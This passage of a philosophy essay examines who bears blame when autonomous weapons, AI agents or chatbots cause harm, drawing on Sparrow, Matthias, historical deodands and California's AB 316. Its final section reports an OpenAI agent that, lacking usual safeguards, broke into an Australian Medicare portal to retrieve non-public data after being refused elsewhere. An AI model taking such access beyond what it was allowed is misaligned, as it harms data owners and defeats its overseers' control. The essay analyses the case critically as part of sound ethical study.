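2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the weapon's limits. In any case, an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
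3. The officer who sent the weapon is not responsible if it really chooses its own targets.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents happen in every war, but Sparrow objects to weapons that make it normal for no one to be responsible for a death. He objects to anti-personnel mines for the same reason, because nobody decides who will step on one. Johnson traced the explosion in her landmine example to the intentions of the mine's designers and the soldiers who laid it. Both can be right, since the soldiers decided to lay the mine but did not decide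 to kill the particular child who stepped on it.

Most readers will want to blame the officer, as they would someone who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will miss. Sparrow agrees when a weapon merely goes astray, but he thinks the comparison fails as weapons become more autonomous, because the officer would then be punished for another agent's choice.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent. One might suspect that a weapon able to make the decision instead of the officer must also be able to bear the blame. Sparrow's example of child soldiers helps answer this suspicion. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices that no adult controls, but understands too little of what he is doing to deserve punishment. So an agent could make decisions without being responsible for them. But few people would excuse an officer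 who armed ten-year-olds on the ground that he could not control whom they shot, and they would think worse of him for it.

### Answering for the risk

The most common reply to both arguments is that people are responsible for using things they cannot predict. A site manager who lets an untested agent swing loads above a busy pavement cannot know that it will kill a particular person, but he can know that it might hurt somebody. He is responsible for taking that risk, much as a man who knows he is prone to seizures is responsible for climbing onto a roof. How much blame he deserves depends on what he knew, what testing he had done and whether he could have closed the pavement.

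A defender of a responsibility gap can reply that if the aircraft killed deliberately, the officer's carelessness does not account for the whole wrong, because taking a careless risk is usually less bad than deliberate killing. If the aircraft has no intentions, nobody deliberately killed the soldiers, and the blame due for carelessness may be all the blame there is. But if it is what Semler calls a deontic moral agent, there is a further wrong for which nobody is to blame.

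Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the robots' actions. A general who accepted it would have a strong motive to test the robots first, and victims' relatives would know whom to confront. Punishing her would also be less unfair than punishing an officer who had agreed to nothing. But agreeing to take the consequences of an act does not make someone guilty of it, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's sentence for murder does not become a murderer.

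### Harm that is nobody's fault

Some gaps in responsibility are tolerable. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society pays through taxes and insurance, as it does for many accidents. People could treat some harm from learning machines the same way. Strict liability laws can also make someone pay for harm without proof of fault, as the owners of dangerous animals sometimes must. A rule like this would compensate the neighbour's family even if everyone at the building firm had been careful.

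It would not give them someone to resent, and Sparrow would say that in war this matters more than money. But List's remark that a shortage of guilty people does not make a hurricane guilty applies to machines too, however much people want a culprit. The argument that the crane agent must be to blame because nobody else is depends on the premise that somebody must be, and the Mars vehicle is a counterexample. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow argues this way. Matthias asks for changes in moral practice and law, and Sparrow wants armies not to use the weapons.

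There is still a reason to tolerate fewer gaps in responsibility for harm caused by machines than for harm caused by the weather. If ignorance were an excuse, a company might profit from leaving its machines poorly tested, while nobody has a similar incentive to make gales harder to predict.

### The chatbot as a separate entity

A company can also try to pass the blame to the machine. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he had not applied before flying. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), a Canadian tribunal interpreted the airline's argument as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission"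 and made the airline pay.

Véliz's worry that blaming algorithms would protect their makers is stronger as a legal argument than as an ethical one. People can blame a machine without blaming its makers any less, but when a court divides liability by percentages, the victim will never collect the share assigned to a chatbot with no money. This gives courts a good reason not to treat machines as defendants, even if some machines deserved blame.

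### A statue, a train and a flood

Courts dealt with killings by things other than people long before there were computers. Plato's proposal to try stones and beasts had counterparts in Greek practice. Pausanias, a travel writer of the second century AD, says that after Theagenes, a champion athlete from the island of Thasos, died, an enemy flogged his bronze statue every night until it fell on the man and killed him. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians threw it into the sea. They were following the Athenian lawgiver Draco, who had banished even lifeless things that fell on people and killed them. When their crops later failed, an oracle told them to recall their exiles. Fishermen netted the statue, and the Thasians put it back and sacrificed to it.

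The trial gave the family a verdict without anyone having to ask what people had done, including whether the nightly flogging had loosened the statue.

In English law, a thing that caused a death, such as a cart or a horse, was called a deodand, from the Latin for "a thing to be given to God". A coroner's jury valued it, and the owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown, whether or not he was at fault. Juries usually named small sums, but they set larger ones after railway accidents, including £1,000 for a train crash at Sonning in 1841. In 1846, Parliament abolished deodands and allowed families to sue when someone's wrongful act or neglect caused a death. Before then, the Crown could have taken the crane or its value, and the neighbour's family would have had no right to the money. The new law let the family claim compensation, but only if they could show that a person or company was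 at fault.

The law developed a defence for harm caused by storms, called an "act of God". In *Nichols v Marsland*, an English case of the 1870s, extraordinary rain burst the banks of ornamental lakes, and the water destroyed four bridges. The owner did not have to pay, because the jury found that she had not been negligent and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated such a flood. The defence is narrow, however. In 1917 the House of Lords refused it to the town of Greenock, which had built a children's paddling pool in the bed of a stream and so caused a flood after heavy rain. The town could not escape liability by calling the rain extraordinary, because it had changed where the water would go. The distinction resembles Floridi and Sanders's idea that natural evil becomes moral evil once people can prevent it.

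### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has barred defendants from relying on the claim that a machine acted by itself. A building firm whose AI agent killed someone might want to compare the agent to a flood, which nobody could have controlled, or to an employee who did wrong on their own account. Both defences start from the barred claim.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil lawsuit who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The Assembly committee's analysis describes AI systems as tools and not as "responsible actors", so a court need only decide which people or companies should answer for the harm. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation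 Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

The ban was largely a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used the defence successfully. TechNet, which represents technology companies, feared that the ban would amount to strict liability. Both TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was at fault. The final text addresses the concern about evidence by expressly letting defendants raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

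Because of these exceptions, the law does not guarantee that there is someone to blame. A company cannot treat its agent's autonomy as an excuse in itself, but the act of God defence rests largely on foreseeability, and a careful company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. A plaintiff suing for negligence still has to prove carelessness, so some harm may go uncompensated. A defendant can also point to the fault of users or victims, and some of the mock jurors shifted fault to them once they could not assign it to the AI.

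### Artificial intelligence, weather and legal persons

Several American states have declared that AI systems are not legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion article, counts at least nine state legislatures that have considered or passed such measures. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. The word "person" in Tennessee's code no longer covers AI, software or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but a June report, High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), suggests that it did not become law.

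Some of the bills cover both AI systems and storms. Missouri House bill *HB 2286* would stop public bodies from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, atmospheric gases, weather, plants or nonhuman animals, among other things. The Regulatory Review reports that Washington's version came three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights, and that its sponsor was responding to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The article says legislators in most of these states did not debate AI on its own terms.

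A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law, for example by owning property or being sued. Being a legal person is different from being a moral agent. A newborn baby is a legal person, but nobody blames it for anything. Companies are legal persons too, and philosophers still argue about whether they can be guilty. The Missouri list also includes both animals that feel pain and gases that don't. So a legislature can deny legal personhood to AI systems and weather without implying that they are alike in any way that matters to blame.

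A separate Missouri bill, *HB 1769*, would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law, but whether they are sentient is a factual question that legislation cannot settle. The Regulatory Review accepts that no present system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or a procedure for considering new evidence, and proposes adding one.

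Lawmakers who seek to deny AI personhood often have a practical motive: they fear that companies will use AI to avoid liability. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports the same concern among lawmakers and legal experts elsewhere. California's law addresses this concern more directly, without any claim about whether machines could ever feel.

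### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was working on a task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

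OpenAI's security team had documented the breach of the Medicare portal by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach a week after that. The breach was public by 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*) and said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

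Officials thus directed their anger at the company. The table applies the main views to the agent itself.

| View | Was the agent to blame? | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have no intentions of their own | No: its aim came from the people who set the task | Only evidence that its aims were really its own |
| Blame requires the capacity to feel | No, unless it feels something | Evidence of feeling |
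| A machine with the right capacities would be responsible | Only if it could see why the data were off limits and stop for that reason | How it behaves when the reasons change |
| Machines are moral agents without being responsible | No, though it may have been the source of an evil | How much damage the breach did |
| Responsibility depends on practices of blame | Only if it can take part in them | Whether criticism would change what it does |
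| No one deserves blame in the basic sense | No, and neither was anyone at OpenAI | None about this breach |

The agent's move from one source to another shows that it was pursuing a goal, as the crane agent does when it finds a way around a cable, but not whether it recognised being locked out as a reason to stop. Engineers could check this by adapting the test with the man and the sack of sand, using a simulated portal that holds either public data or data that clearly belong to someone else. If the agent broke in equally often in both cases, it would seem not to recognise someone else's ownership as a reason to stop, which would make it more like a storm than a human burglar.

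An AI agent that works without the usual safeguards and can reach other people's computers poses an obvious risk of break-ins. Matthias's argument therefore may not excuse OpenAI, even though the company could hardly have predicted a break-in at this portal on this morning. Whether OpenAI was careless depends on what it did to limit the risk. Services Australia may share some responsibility for the weakness in its portal. If a gale had blown the files out of a window, people would have asked who left the window open, and if a burglar had climbed in, they would have asked mostly about the burglar. With an AI agent, investigators have to ask about both the portal's security and whoever deployed the agent.

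OpenAI's staff knew about the breach by 12 August at the latest, but they didn't tell the agency for another four weeks. Nothing the agent did that morning explains this delay, so the people who could have emailed the agency sooner have to account for it.
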